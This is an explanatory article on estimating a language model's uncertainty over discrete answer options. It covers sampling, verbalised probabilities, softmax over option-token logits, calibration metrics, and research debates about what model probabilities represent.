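# Estimating a language model's uncertainty over discrete choices: repeated sampling, verbalised probabilities and token logits

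## How a language model's output becomes a distribution over options

A large language model is a program that continues text. Many of its uses involve choosing from a fixed list of options, such as the possible answers to an exam question, the replies to a survey item, or the folders an email could belong in. The model normally returns one option and no information about the others. Estimating its uncertainty means assigning a probability to every option. Researchers do this by asking the same question many times and counting the answers, by asking the model to write down the probabilities, or by deriving them from the scores the model computes before it writes anything.

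### Tokens, logits and softmax

Language models handle text as tokens, which are words, fragments of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary of tens or hundreds of thousands of entries. They write one token at a time. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial on randomness in AI systems, go through a single step. The network condenses the text so far into a list of numbers and compares that list with a learned list for each token in the vocabulary. The comparison yields one raw score per token, the logit. Logits can be negative, and they have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each logit and dividing by the total:

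pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i.

Suppose a question has options A, B, C and D, the prompt asks for the letter alone, and the logits of the four letters are 3.0, 2.0, 0.5 and 0.0. Their exponentials are 20.09, 7.39, 1.65 and 1.00, which sum to 30.12, so the probabilities are about 0.667, 0.245, 0.055 and 0.033. In a real model the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so a little probability goes to tokens that name no option, such as "The" or a line break. Dropping those tokens and rescaling the letters to sum to one gives the option-token probabilities. These are the same four numbers as before, because the ratio between two letters' probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits. A's logit is one higher than B's, so A is e ≈ 2.72 times as probable.

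A decoding rule then picks the token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, which here is A. In sampling, the software generates a random number between 0 and 1 and returns A if the number is below 0.667, B if it is between 0.667 and 0.912, C if it is between 0.912 and 0.967, and D if it is higher. As Hydari and Iqbal stress, the scoring is deterministic under fixed numerical conditions, so the randomness comes only from the draw.

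Most software lets the user adjust the probabilities before sampling by setting a temperature, T. Every logit is divided by T before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the most likely option and a high one spreads it more evenly, but the order of the options stays the same.

| Temperature | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.874 | 0.118 | 0.006 | 0.002 |
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.245 | 0.055 | 0.033 |
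| 2 | 0.473 | 0.287 | 0.135 | 0.105 |

Temperature zero would mean dividing by zero, so programs that accept it usually switch to greedy decoding. "The probability that the model answers A" is therefore undefined until the settings are specified. The answer distribution is the set of probabilities with which a model would give each option under stated settings. Users cannot always control those settings. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), a request that sets the temperature can return an error on Claude Haiku 5.5, launched in October 2026.

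### Three ways to estimate the distribution

Repeated sampling means asking the same question many times at a non-zero temperature and using the share of replies that choose each option as its estimated probability. Twenty replies to the example might contain fourteen As, five Bs, one C and no D, giving estimates of 0.70, 0.25, 0.05 and 0. The method needs only ordinary replies, but it can easily miss rare options. In the example, about half of all batches of twenty would contain no D. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) drew fifty replies per question at temperature 1.

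A verbalised distribution is a set of probabilities, one for each option, that the model writes in a single reply, for instance "A 70%, B 20%, C 5%, D 5%". The model generates these figures as tokens, and the 70% need not match how often it would answer A if asked repeatedly. In an older, related method called verbalised confidence, the model writes only the probability that its own answer is correct. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, trained GPT-3 to add this probability to its answers to arithmetic problems.

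To get a distribution from token logits, we take the scores of A, B, C and D at the answer position and apply the softmax to those four scores. This gives 0.667, 0.245, 0.055 and 0.033, with no sampling error. *Instinct vs. Reflection* (2026) describes the usual procedure, which is to choose single-token labels, end the prompt with a fixed phrase such as "Final answer:", and read the next-token probabilities there. The method works only where the model's operator exposes those probabilities.

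### What the distribution is for

A one-letter reply looks the same whether the model gave A a probability of 0.667 or 0.99. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) compares two models that are both right 90% of the time. If only one model's confidence tracks its correctness, only its users can pick out the doubtful answers and check them. The paper also reviews the public reports on nine recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The reports give results on dozens of benchmarks but no figures on whether confidence matches accuracy, so anyone who depends on that property has to measure it.

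Some survey researchers put questions to a model in place of human respondents, and they want to know what share of people would pick each option. If a quarter of a population would answer B, a model that always returns A matches the majority but misses that quarter. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) gave GPT-4o descriptions of imaginary respondents and put each survey question to each respondent fifty times. All fifty answers were identical in 57% of the respondent-question pairs.

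The third use is training, where a model that supplies labels (the teacher) can pass on its answers to another model (the student). The student can be trained on a hard label, which names a single option, here A, or a soft label, which gives every option a probability, here 0.667, 0.245, 0.055 and 0.033. The case for soft labels predates the use of language models as annotators. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites a line of work on human annotators, who often disagree, in which keeping only the majority answer can discard real structure in the data.

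### Measures of quality

A model is calibrated when stated probability agrees with observed frequency, so that answers given 70% are right about 70% of the time. Calibration is a property of many answers together, and no single answer can show it. Expected calibration error, or ECE, estimates the departure from it. One sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and the fraction correct in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of answers:

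ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

The Brier score, which needs no bins, is the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Ties count as half, and an AUROC of 0.5 is chance level.

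A model's confidences can rank its answers well, giving a good AUROC, and still be poorly calibrated, giving a high ECE. For example, a model might give five answers with confidence 0.95, four of them right, and five with confidence 0.85, one of them right. There are 25 ways to pair a right answer with a wrong one. The right answer has the higher confidence in 16 pairs, the same confidence in 8 and the lower confidence in 1, so AUROC is (16 + 4) / 25 = 0.80. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 for the first five answers and 0.65 for the other five, so ECE is 0.40. The first row of the table shows this example, and the other rows show the results for the same ten answers with different confidences.

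| Confidence in the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.38 | 0.80 |
| 0.80 and 0.20 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.80 |
| 0.50 and 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Replacing 0.95 with 0.80 and 0.85 with 0.20 corrects the calibration and leaves AUROC unchanged. Any rescaling that keeps the order leaves AUROC unchanged, as Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*. In the last row, the model attaches its overall accuracy to every answer, so its ECE is perfect but its confidence doesn't help identify the errors. The Brier score differs across all three rows because it penalises both poor calibration and failure to separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

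Which measure matters depends on the use. A ranking is enough to decide which answers a person should check first. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC, which measures only ranking, because verbalised confidence is often on the wrong scale. AUROC is reasonable for ranking answers, but it does not test the probabilities that make up a soft label.

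ECE figures from different papers also may not be comparable, because the same model could score differently depending on how ECE is calculated. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) put equal numbers of predictions in each of ten bins and counted only the most probable option. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) used ten bins of equal width and counted all four options of every question.

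Two further measures don't need a correct answer. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions; 0 means they are identical and 1 means they don't overlap. The twenty sampled replies above are 0.038 from the option-token probabilities, and a model that always answers A is 0.333 from them. For scale, *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) measured how far simple guesses were from the real answers of groups of people. Giving every option an equal share was off by 0.363 on average, and putting all the probability on the most popular option was off by about 0.71.

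Entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, measures the spread of a single distribution. It is zero when one option holds all the probability and largest when all options are equally likely. The example has an entropy of 0.887, which is 64% of the maximum, ln 4 = 1.386. *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark for simulating human behaviour, uses entropy normalised in this way to measure how much people disagree on a question. A spread-out distribution may reflect missing knowledge or a question with several defensible answers, and entropy does not distinguish between them.

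### How later training changes the probabilities

Developers train a model in stages, and each stage changes its logits. They first pretrain it to predict the next token in a large body of text, which produces a base model. Instruction tuning then trains the model on example requests paired with good replies, and reinforcement learning rewards outputs that people prefer or that pass an automatic check.

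Base models tend to be well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) showed this for GPT-4 on part of MMLU, a set of exam questions from 57 subjects, but calibration got much worse after the later stages of training. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues repeated the comparison on six newer pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, using the probabilities of the tokens A to D. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average and raised expected calibration error (ECE) by 0.131. Presenting the question in chat format added another 0.027 to ECE. In the smaller of their two Qwen3 models, accuracy rose from 67.7% to 73.0% while ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.24.

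Nakkiran and colleagues offer an explanation. If a base model gives 70% to answers that are right 60% of the time, lowering that probability would improve its predictions, and pretraining probably makes such an easy correction. Rewarding correct answers does not correct probabilities in this way. Suppose that, over many questions like the example, the options prove correct at exactly the rates 0.667, 0.245, 0.055 and 0.033. A model that samples its answers at those rates is right 51% of the time, and a model that always answers A is right 67% of the time. The second model earns more reward, although its probabilities no longer match the rates at which the options are correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) report that models trained on automatically checked answers become overconfident when they are wrong.

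Reinforcement learning is probably only part of the cause. Jang and colleagues asked successive versions of OLMo-2, a model with a fully public training pipeline, to draw answers from distributions stated in the prompt. The average total variation distance from the target rose from 0.236 for the base model to 0.321 after instruction tuning, 0.411 after preference training and 0.442 after reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports a result that seems to point the other way. Supervised training lowered the ECE of a Qwen3 model that had already gone through reinforcement learning to 0.034, compared with 0.135 after further reinforcement learning. But that supervised training used examples of the tasks in the test, which measured confidence in checkable answers. General instruction tuning has no comparable target for its probabilities.

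Rescaling the logits can correct some of the miscalibration caused by training on human feedback. Kadavath and colleagues found that changing the temperature made models trained this way fairly well calibrated again on several tests. Users who can change the temperature only through a provider's setting may not be able to raise it enough. On some of the prompts that Jang and colleagues gave GPT-4o, the top two logits were 14 units apart. Recovering a 70/30 split from that gap would take a temperature near 17, but the interface allows a maximum of 2.

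## What the probabilities are probabilities of

Rescaling a model's probabilities only makes sense if there is something they should match. Researchers consider at least four possible targets, and they use "uncertainty" and "confidence" for all of them.

### Four quantities

The answer distribution describes how often the model would give each option under stated settings. Anyone can check an estimate of it by asking the model more times, even without knowing which option is right.

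The correctness probability is the chance that a given answer is right. Estimating it takes many questions with known answers.

An event probability is the chance that something happens in the world, such as a coin landing heads. It does not depend on which model estimates it.

The population spread is the share of a given group of people who would choose each option. It depends on the group, and it exists even for questions with no right answer.

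*Interpreting Predictive Probabilities* (Baan, Fernández and colleagues, 2024) shows how the usual description of calibration, that an event given 70% should happen 70% of the time, blurs the correctness probability with the population spread. The "event" can be that the model's answer is right or that a human annotator picks that label. A test of correctness averages over questions, whereas a test of the population spread needs a match on every question. Suppose annotators label comments as offensive or harmless, and 90% of them choose "offensive" for half of the comments and 30% for the other half. A model that gives "offensive" 60% for every comment is perfectly calibrated against the pooled labels, 60% of which are "offensive", but its total variation distance from the annotators' spread is 0.3 on every comment.

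A flat distribution can mean either that people disagree or that the model lacks knowledge, so Baan and colleagues argue that one distribution cannot represent both well. They would use the model's distribution to represent the spread of human opinion and train a separate component to predict the model's errors.

### A coin that lands heads 60% of the time

Wagner and Abend's position paper *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?* (2025, revised May 2026) uses a biased coin to distinguish these quantities. Suppose everyone involved knows that the chance of heads is 60%.

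Suppose a model that only completes text receives the words "The coin landed on". Its probabilities should reflect how often writers continue with "heads" or "tails". Writers favour "heads", and models learn this pattern, so "heads" might get 75% (an illustrative figure).

A model trained to predict correctly should answer "heads" every time. Like the model that always answered A, it will be right more often this way than if it answered at the true rates (60% of tosses instead of 52%).

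If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, a model asked for the chance of heads should write "60%" on every run. Its token probabilities are therefore concentrated on the figure 60, and the uncertainty about the coin is expressed in the content of the reply.

| Task | Heads | Tails | Where the figures appear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete "The coin landed on" | 0.75 | 0.25 | Token probabilities |
| Call the next toss | 1 | 0 | Token probabilities |
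| State the chance | 0.60 | 0.40 | Text of the reply |

All three models do their task well. The model that calls the toss has an answer distribution of 1 for "heads" and 0 for "tails", but "heads" has a correctness probability of 0.6. The population spread could differ from both. People who cared only about being right would all call heads, but Wagner and Abend note that people tend to add some randomness to such choices.

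Some evidence suggests that later training moves real models from completing text towards acting on a goal. Li, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting vs. Acting*, found that models trained on human feedback got worse at predicting the next token of arbitrary documents. These models put much of their probability on stretches of text that recur across many replies to the same prompt. Li and colleagues suggest that the models build long, coherent replies around these stretches.

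### Wagner and Abend's case for stated probabilities

Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants an event probability should have the model state it in its output. They treat a text as the work of an agent who has observed certain things, holds certain beliefs and has a goal in writing. Their argument has six steps:

1. An ideal language model gives each continuation the probability with which an agent in the situation set by the prompt would write it.
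2. If the agent saw the outcome and always reports it, these probabilities equal the event probabilities. Real writers do not report everything. Language models have described bananas as green, presumably because people seldom bother to mention that a banana is yellow.
3. If the agent did not see the outcome and has to predict it, two conditions together make the probabilities match. The agent's estimate of the chance must be correct, and the agent must give each answer at the rate at which it believes that answer to be true.
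4. An agent who wants to be right will not answer at those rates. It will always give the likeliest answer.
5. Instruction tuning, training on rewards and prompts in the form of questions all push a model towards this kind of prediction.
6. An agent asked for the probability itself is most accurate when it reports its own estimate. The match with the event then depends only on whether the estimate is correct.

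For an unobserved outcome they write the probability of an answer as a sum over the rules an agent might use to turn beliefs into answers:

P(answer | prompt) = Σ_f P(f | prompt) · P(f gives the answer)

For example, suppose an agent estimates the probability of heads as 0.6, and the prompt makes it 80% likely that the agent always gives the likeliest answer and 20% likely that it gives each answer with the probability it believes that outcome has. The probability that it answers "heads" is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.92. An agent that estimated 0.92 and always answered in the second way would produce the same figure, so we can't infer an agent's estimate from 0.92 alone.

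Wagner and Abend argue that it is a category error to treat instruction-tuned models' overconfident token probabilities as a calibration failure, since a model meant to answer correctly should give its best guess every time, however doubtful that guess is. In one of their examples, two models are asked for a person's date of birth. One gives only a date, and the other adds a hedge. Each should repeat its date on every run if it has no better candidate, so a high probability of generating the date doesn't show that the hedge was unnecessary.

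The arithmetic behind steps 3 and 4 is hard to dispute, but step 5 is more open to question because it describes how actual models behave. A pure predictor would put probability 1 on its most likely option, so its token probabilities would carry no information beyond the answer. Real models do not go that far. Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 models on outcomes that the available facts leave uncertain, such as whether a US resident with certain census characteristics earned more than $50,000. When they read the probabilities of the answer letters, base models overstated the uncertainty, while instruction-tuned models gave probabilities near 0 and 1 however uncertain the outcome was. Asking the instruction-tuned models to state the probability as a number improved their calibration substantially.

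This much agrees with Wagner and Abend, but the letter probabilities also ranked people well by their real chances, consistently a little better than the stated numbers did. A tuned model's token probabilities therefore contain information about the event, so "category error" seems too strong a term for using them. They are on the wrong scale to serve as event probabilities, but someone with labelled examples could rescale them.

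Wagner and Abend concede that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but argue that the two methods are meant to measure different things. A model that learned more about the coin would state a more accurate probability, whereas a model that became a better predictor would move its token probabilities further from 60%.

The argument also relies on talk of an agent's beliefs, and it is unclear whether a language model has any. Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, ask whether researchers can measure a model's credence, meaning its degree of belief in a proposition. They think it plausible that models have credences, but find the evidence inconclusive, and they doubt all the usual ways of measuring them:

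- A stated confidence is one draw from several that the model could have written.
- The shares in repeated answers depend on the temperature and other sampling settings, which the user chooses. Sampling at temperature 1 from the full vocabulary is the least arbitrary choice because it matches training, but nobody has shown why the resulting shares should track belief.
- Output probabilities belong to tokens, and beliefs concern propositions. If a model gives "Yes" 70% and "probably" 12%, there is no obvious way to combine the two into one degree of belief.

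Most practical uses don't require an answer to this question. We can check whether "60%" is right about the coin against a record of tosses, without knowing what goes on inside the model.

### Hu and Levy's case for direct readout

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, seem to recommend the opposite. They advise measuring the probabilities because asking is less faithful to the model. They wanted to know what models have learned about English. Their direct method gives the model a fragment such as "The keys to the cabinet" and compares the probabilities of "is" and "are" as the next word. Their prompted method quotes the fragment, asks what word is most likely to come next, and compares the probabilities of the same two words after the question. They write that a model that performed the prompted task perfectly should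 give identical distributions in both cases.

They tested six models, three sizes of Flan-T5 and three from the GPT-3 family, on four tasks:

- predicting the last word of a sentence;
- choosing the more plausible of two endings, as in "The archer released the arrow" against "The archer released the interview";
- judging whether a single sentence is good English;
- choosing the better of two sentences.

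The direct method nearly always did best. The further the task and wording were from plain next-word prediction, the less the prompted results correlated with the direct ones. Hu and Levy conclude that a model can fail a prompted grammar test even when its probabilities reflect the grammar. They compare this to the distinction linguists draw between competence (what a speaker knows) and performance (what the speaker does on a given occasion). They note that they tested only three kinds of prompt, without worked examples, on a small set of models.

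Wagner and Abend rightly reject the claim that the two distributions are identical. Suppose "are" follows the fragment 70% of the time. Then "are" is the correct answer when the question asks for the most likely next word, and a model that gave this answer only 70% of the time would be wrong the other 30%. A perfect model would give "are" a probability of 0.7 after the fragment and nearly 1 after the question.

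This objection explains only some of Hu and Levy's results. In the last-word task, they scored the logarithm of the probability given to the word that actually came next, so a model that puts most of its probability on its best guess scores very badly whenever that guess is wrong. In the other three tasks, they scored which alternative had the higher probability, and concentrating probability on the likelier alternative does not change that. The lower accuracy of prompting in those tasks therefore needs another explanation, most likely that small models handled the questions badly.

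Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, repeated the comparison between direct measurement and prompting on 21 open models with up to 405 billion parameters. In their grammar test, models under 70 billion parameters did better with direct measurement and larger ones did better with prompting. The two methods still often disagreed, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

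Song and colleagues also checked whether a model has privileged access to its own probabilities. If it does, its prompted answers should predict its own probabilities better than they predict those of a nearly identical model, such as the same model trained from a different random starting point. They found no such advantage.

The two positions conflict less than their titles suggest, because they mostly concern different quantities. Hu and Levy want the distribution over text that a model has learned, which the token probabilities give directly. Wagner and Abend want the probability of an event. Song and colleagues' result is a problem for anyone who asks a model to describe its own answer distribution. It matters much less to someone who asks how likely a coin is to land heads, because the answer has to match the coin, whether or not it matches the model's token probabilities.

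For the prompted method, both linguistic studies measured the token probabilities of answer words such as "1" and "2", and neither tested written percentages. Reading the probabilities of A, B, C and D after a multiple-choice question therefore counts as a prompted method in Hu and Levy's comparison, and their results give no reason to prefer it to a verbalised distribution.

### When the quantities coincide

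On an easy question with an undisputed answer, all four quantities are close to 1 for the same option, so we can't use such questions to tell which quantity a method measures. Cruz and colleagues make a related point about exam-style benchmarks, where every question has one correct answer. A model that is right 95% of the time and always gives its answer probability 1 has an ECE of only 0.05, although it expresses no uncertainty.

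The answer distribution can match the correctness probability in base models. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled answers from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four sets of questions, and compared the share of the most frequent answer with how often that answer was right. The match was reliably good only for base models that replied in a single word or a sentence, and not for instruction-tuned models or base models that reasoned before answering. They theorise that pretraining can correct a base model's answer shares only if the model can predict, before its first word, how likely it is to end up with each answer. This seems compatible with Wagner and Abend, because in text about trivia or arithmetic a question is usually followed by the right answer, which is close to the case of an agent who saw the outcome and reports it.

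The correctness probability equals the event probability when the answer names the outcome of an uncertain event and everyone has the same information. For example, if a coin lands heads with probability 0.6, the answer "heads" is correct with probability 0.6. A settled fact, such as a date of birth, involves no chance, so a correctness probability of 0.6 reflects only the limits of what the model has learned.

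The population spread is an event probability when the event is itself a person's reply, as in "Which option will a randomly chosen voter pick?" Otherwise the two can differ widely. If 101 annotators answer a two-option question and each is independently right 60% of the time, about 60% of them will choose the correct option, but the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If the annotators share a misconception, a large majority can be wrong, so the spread can instead overstate the probability that the majority is right.

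### Which quantity each use needs

| Use | Quantity needed | Value for the coin |
|---|---|---|
| Anticipating what a deployed model will answer | Answer distribution | Heads 1, tails 0 |
| Choosing which answers a person should check | Correctness probability | 0.6 for the answer "heads" |
| Forecasts and risk estimates | Event probability | Heads 0.6, tails 0.4 |
| Standing in for survey respondents | Population spread | Share of people who would call heads |

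The same probabilities can be right for one use and harmful in another. Wagner and Abend give an example based on a 2022 survey of American adults about the shape of Earth: 80% round, 10% flat and 10% not sure. A model that simulates the survey should reproduce those shares, but if a model answered the public by sampling from them, it would tell about one person in ten that Earth is flat. Wagner and Abend would prefer a single reply that describes how opinion is divided and what the evidence supports.

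The right labels for training a student on a teacher's output depend on what the student is for. In the coin example, the teacher calls heads every time, so a student meant to imitate it needs the labels 1 for heads and 0 for tails, which the teacher's token probabilities supply. If the student is meant to learn about the coin, it needs 0.6 and 0.4, which must come from the teacher's stated estimate or from recorded tosses. Either set of labels will do if the student only has to call the next toss, because both lead it to favour heads. The choice matters when someone uses the student's probabilities. Scored against real tosses, a confidence of 0.6 in heads has a better Brier score (0.24) than a confidence of 1 (0.40). However, a student trained on 0.6 and 0.4 imitates the teacher less well, because if it samples its replies it will call tails 40% of the time, which the teacher never does.

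## Softmax over the tokens that name the options

To read a distribution over the options from the token scores, we need a prompt that makes the next token name an option. The resulting probabilities apply only to that token.

### The procedure

In the usual format, the prompt gives the question, lists the options under the labels A, B, C and D, and ends with "Answer:". Kadavath and colleagues consider it crucial to list the options. If the question is who was the first US president and there is no list, the model divides its probability between "Washington", "George Washington" and longer replies that mean the same thing. With a list, one letter covers all of them. The steps are:

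1. Ask for the letter alone, and end the prompt where the letter should come.
2. Read the log-probability of each letter at that position, if the provider exposes it.
3. Convert the log-probabilities to probabilities and add up the variants of each letter. "A" and " A", with a leading space, are separate tokens.
4. Discard all other tokens, but record how much probability they held.
5. Divide each letter's total by the sum for all the letters.

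A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant that is the same for every token, so a softmax over either gives the same result. Song and Park (2026), in *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes*, use a short version of the procedure. They instruct the model to output only a letter, limit the reply to one token and apply the softmax to the logits of A, B, C and D. Lovering, Krumdick and colleagues (2024), in *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts*, include the third step. For the answer "red", they add up the probabilities of "red" and "Red", each with and without a leading space.

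Suppose the model from the earlier example often starts its reply with a word instead of a letter, so that the letters hold only 60% of the probability:

| Option | "A", "B", ... | " A", " B", ... | Total | Rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.310 | 0.090 | 0.400 | 0.667 |
| B | 0.120 | 0.027 | 0.147 | 0.245 |
| C | 0.028 | 0.005 | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| D | 0.018 | 0.002 | 0.020 | 0.033 |
| All other tokens | | | 0.400 | discarded |

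### What rescaling hides

The rescaled figures are the same as when the letters held nearly all the probability, but now they describe only 60% of the replies. The other 40% might begin with "The" or "I", and the probabilities at this position do not show how those replies end. Here are three possibilities:

| The other 40% of replies | A | B | C | D | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose options in the same ratio as the letters | 0.667 | 0.245 | 0.055 | 0.033 | 0 |
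| Always choose B | 0.400 | 0.547 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0 |
| Refuse to answer | 0.400 | 0.147 | 0.033 | 0.020 | 0.400 |

Rescaling assumes the case in the first row. In the second row, B is the most common answer, although the rescaled probabilities favour A by a wide margin. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues, 2023) gives a test for whether this can happen. The discarded probability cannot change the winner if it is smaller than the gap between the top two options. Here the discarded probability is 0.40 and the gap is 0.253, so the winner can change. If every reply ends in some option, the total variation distance between the rescaled probabilities and the true answer distribution is at most the discarded probability. In the second row, that distance is 0.302.

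A lettered list usually leaves little probability on tokens that don't name an option. In the six models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested, a lettered list and one worked example brought the options' share of the probability close to 100%. But a high share shows only that the model has picked up the format. On MMLU questions without a worked example, showing the options but not the question raised their share from 0 to 67% on average. Adding the question raised the share by only 3 more percentage points, but raised accuracy by 12 points.

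Researchers disagree about what to do when the share is low. Lovering and colleagues don't interpret the split between options when the options hold only 30% of the probability, and start to take it seriously above about 75%. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, prefer rescaled probabilities in general. They calculated the ECE of five small instruction-tuned models on five datasets, with five prompts each, before and after rescaling. The two figures differed by 0.149 on average, and by more than 0.20 in 24% of cases. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B-Instruct classifying film reviews as positive or negative, where rescaling reduced ECE from 0.891 to 0.066. The raw probabilities must have been close to zero for answers that were mostly right. The ratio between the labels was informative even though the labels held very little of the total probability,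 so a low share is a reason to check the written replies but doesn't prove that the rescaled figures are wrong.

Rescaling also makes the options' probabilities sum to one when every option is wrong. Kadavath and colleagues found that offering "none of the above" as an option is a poor remedy. When they replaced the last option of each MMLU question with it, accuracy and calibration both fell considerably. Even their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, chose the new option too rarely, and twenty worked examples in the prompt did not correct this.

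### Options longer than one token

Sometimes it is better to leave out the letters and score the text of each option. Two of the older base models that Wiegreffe and colleagues tested were most accurate when the prompt contained the question alone. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it, so its log-probability is a sum:

log P(option) = Σⱼ log P(tokenⱼ | prompt, earlier tokens)

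Every extra token multiplies the product by a number below one, which puts long options at a disadvantage. The length-normalised score therefore divides the sum by the number of tokens, L:

score(option) = (1 / L) · Σⱼ log P(tokenⱼ | prompt, earlier tokens)

Suppose the question is where the United Nations has its headquarters, and the options are "Geneva" and "New York City". "Geneva" is one token with probability 0.20, and the three tokens of "New York City" have probabilities 0.30, 0.90 and 0.60.

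| | Geneva | New York City |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the text | 0.200 | 0.162 |
| Summed log-probability | −1.61 | −1.82 |
| Length-normalised log-probability | −1.61 | −0.61 |
| Rescaled from the sum | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Rescaled from the length-normalised score | 0.27 | 0.73 |

The two scores rank different options first. Only the summed score is the log-probability that the model writes the option's text. The length-normalised score favours options whose later words are easy to guess from the earlier ones, as "York" is after "New". It can be useful for choosing an answer, but there is no reason to expect probabilities computed from it to be calibrated.

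Neither score accounts for competition between different wordings of the same answer. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a question about what a person should use to submerge himself in water, with options that include "whirlpool bath" and "puddle". A model may be confident that the answer is some kind of bath but give most of that probability to "bathtub", which is not an option. The rare phrase "whirlpool bath" gets very little, so "puddle" can score higher. The same thing happens if the options for the most populous nation in North America are "U.S. of A." and "Canada".

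They divide the probability of each option after the question by its probability after a neutral prompt such as "the answer is:". They call the logarithm of this ratio domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI). Suppose "whirlpool bath" has probability 0.0002 after the question and 0.000001 after the neutral prompt, while "puddle" has 0.001 and 0.0001. After the question, "puddle" is five times as probable as "whirlpool bath", but the ratio for "whirlpool bath" is 200, twenty times the ratio of 10 for "puddle". By Bayes' theorem, rescaling the ratios to sum to one gives the probabilities that would follow if all the options had been equally likely before the question. That assumption is reasonable for an exam, but not for sorting emails into folders when one folder receives most of the mail.

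No score was best on every dataset. These are the accuracies that Holtzman and colleagues report for the largest GPT-3 model on three of them:

| Dataset | Summed | Length-normalised | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (continuing a passage) | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |

For instruction-tuned models, a lettered list is now the better choice. It removes most of the competition between wordings. Wiegreffe and colleagues also found that the PMI correction generally reduced the accuracy of the strongest models they tested. In *HEAD-QA v2*, Correa-Guillén, Gómez-Rodríguez and Vilares (2025) tried both approaches on Spanish healthcare exams translated into English. Llama-3.1-70B answered 83% of questions correctly when it saw all the options and wrote the number of its choice, but only 54%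 when they compared the length-normalised scores of the option texts. They attribute the lower accuracy partly to scoring each option separately, which prevents the model from comparing the options and eliminating some.

### Preferences for letters and positions

With letters, a model may favour one regardless of the option it stands for. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, gave models 1,000 MMLU questions in which each letter was correct 250 times. LLaMA-30B chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%. Its accuracy on MMLU rose from 53.1% to 68.2% when the researchers moved every correct answer to A, and fell to 41.2% when they moved every correct answer to D. All 20 models they tested favoured some letter, but the favoured letter varied, even within a family of models trained on the same data.

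The cause could be the letter itself or the position in the list. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues grouped questions by whether the correct answer was A, B, C or D, and measured the standard deviation of GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy across the four groups. On MMLU, it was 5.5 points with the normal list. Shuffling the labels, so that the list might run B, D, A, C, left it almost unchanged at 5.1, but removing the labels and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. The letters were therefore the main cause in this model, though some others still preferred certain positions after the letters were removed. Telling GPT-3.5 Turbo that the options were in random order did not reduce the bias.

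The standard repair is to ask the question with the options in several orders and average the probabilities that each option receives:

P(option) = (1 / K) · Σₖ P(the option's letter in order k)

Here K is the number of orders. Using every order of four options takes 24 prompts. Rotating the list takes four, and still puts each option under each letter once.

Suppose a model would label a comment "offensive" with probability 0.6 and "harmless" with probability 0.4 if it had no letter preference, but it favours A over B by 0.7 to 0.3. If the two influences multiply, "offensive" gets (0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 0.778 as option A and 0.391 as option B. The average is 0.585, slightly flatter than the unbiased 0.6. Zheng and colleagues observed this flattening in real models, where rotation made the distributions markedly smoother and sometimes overturned confident answers.

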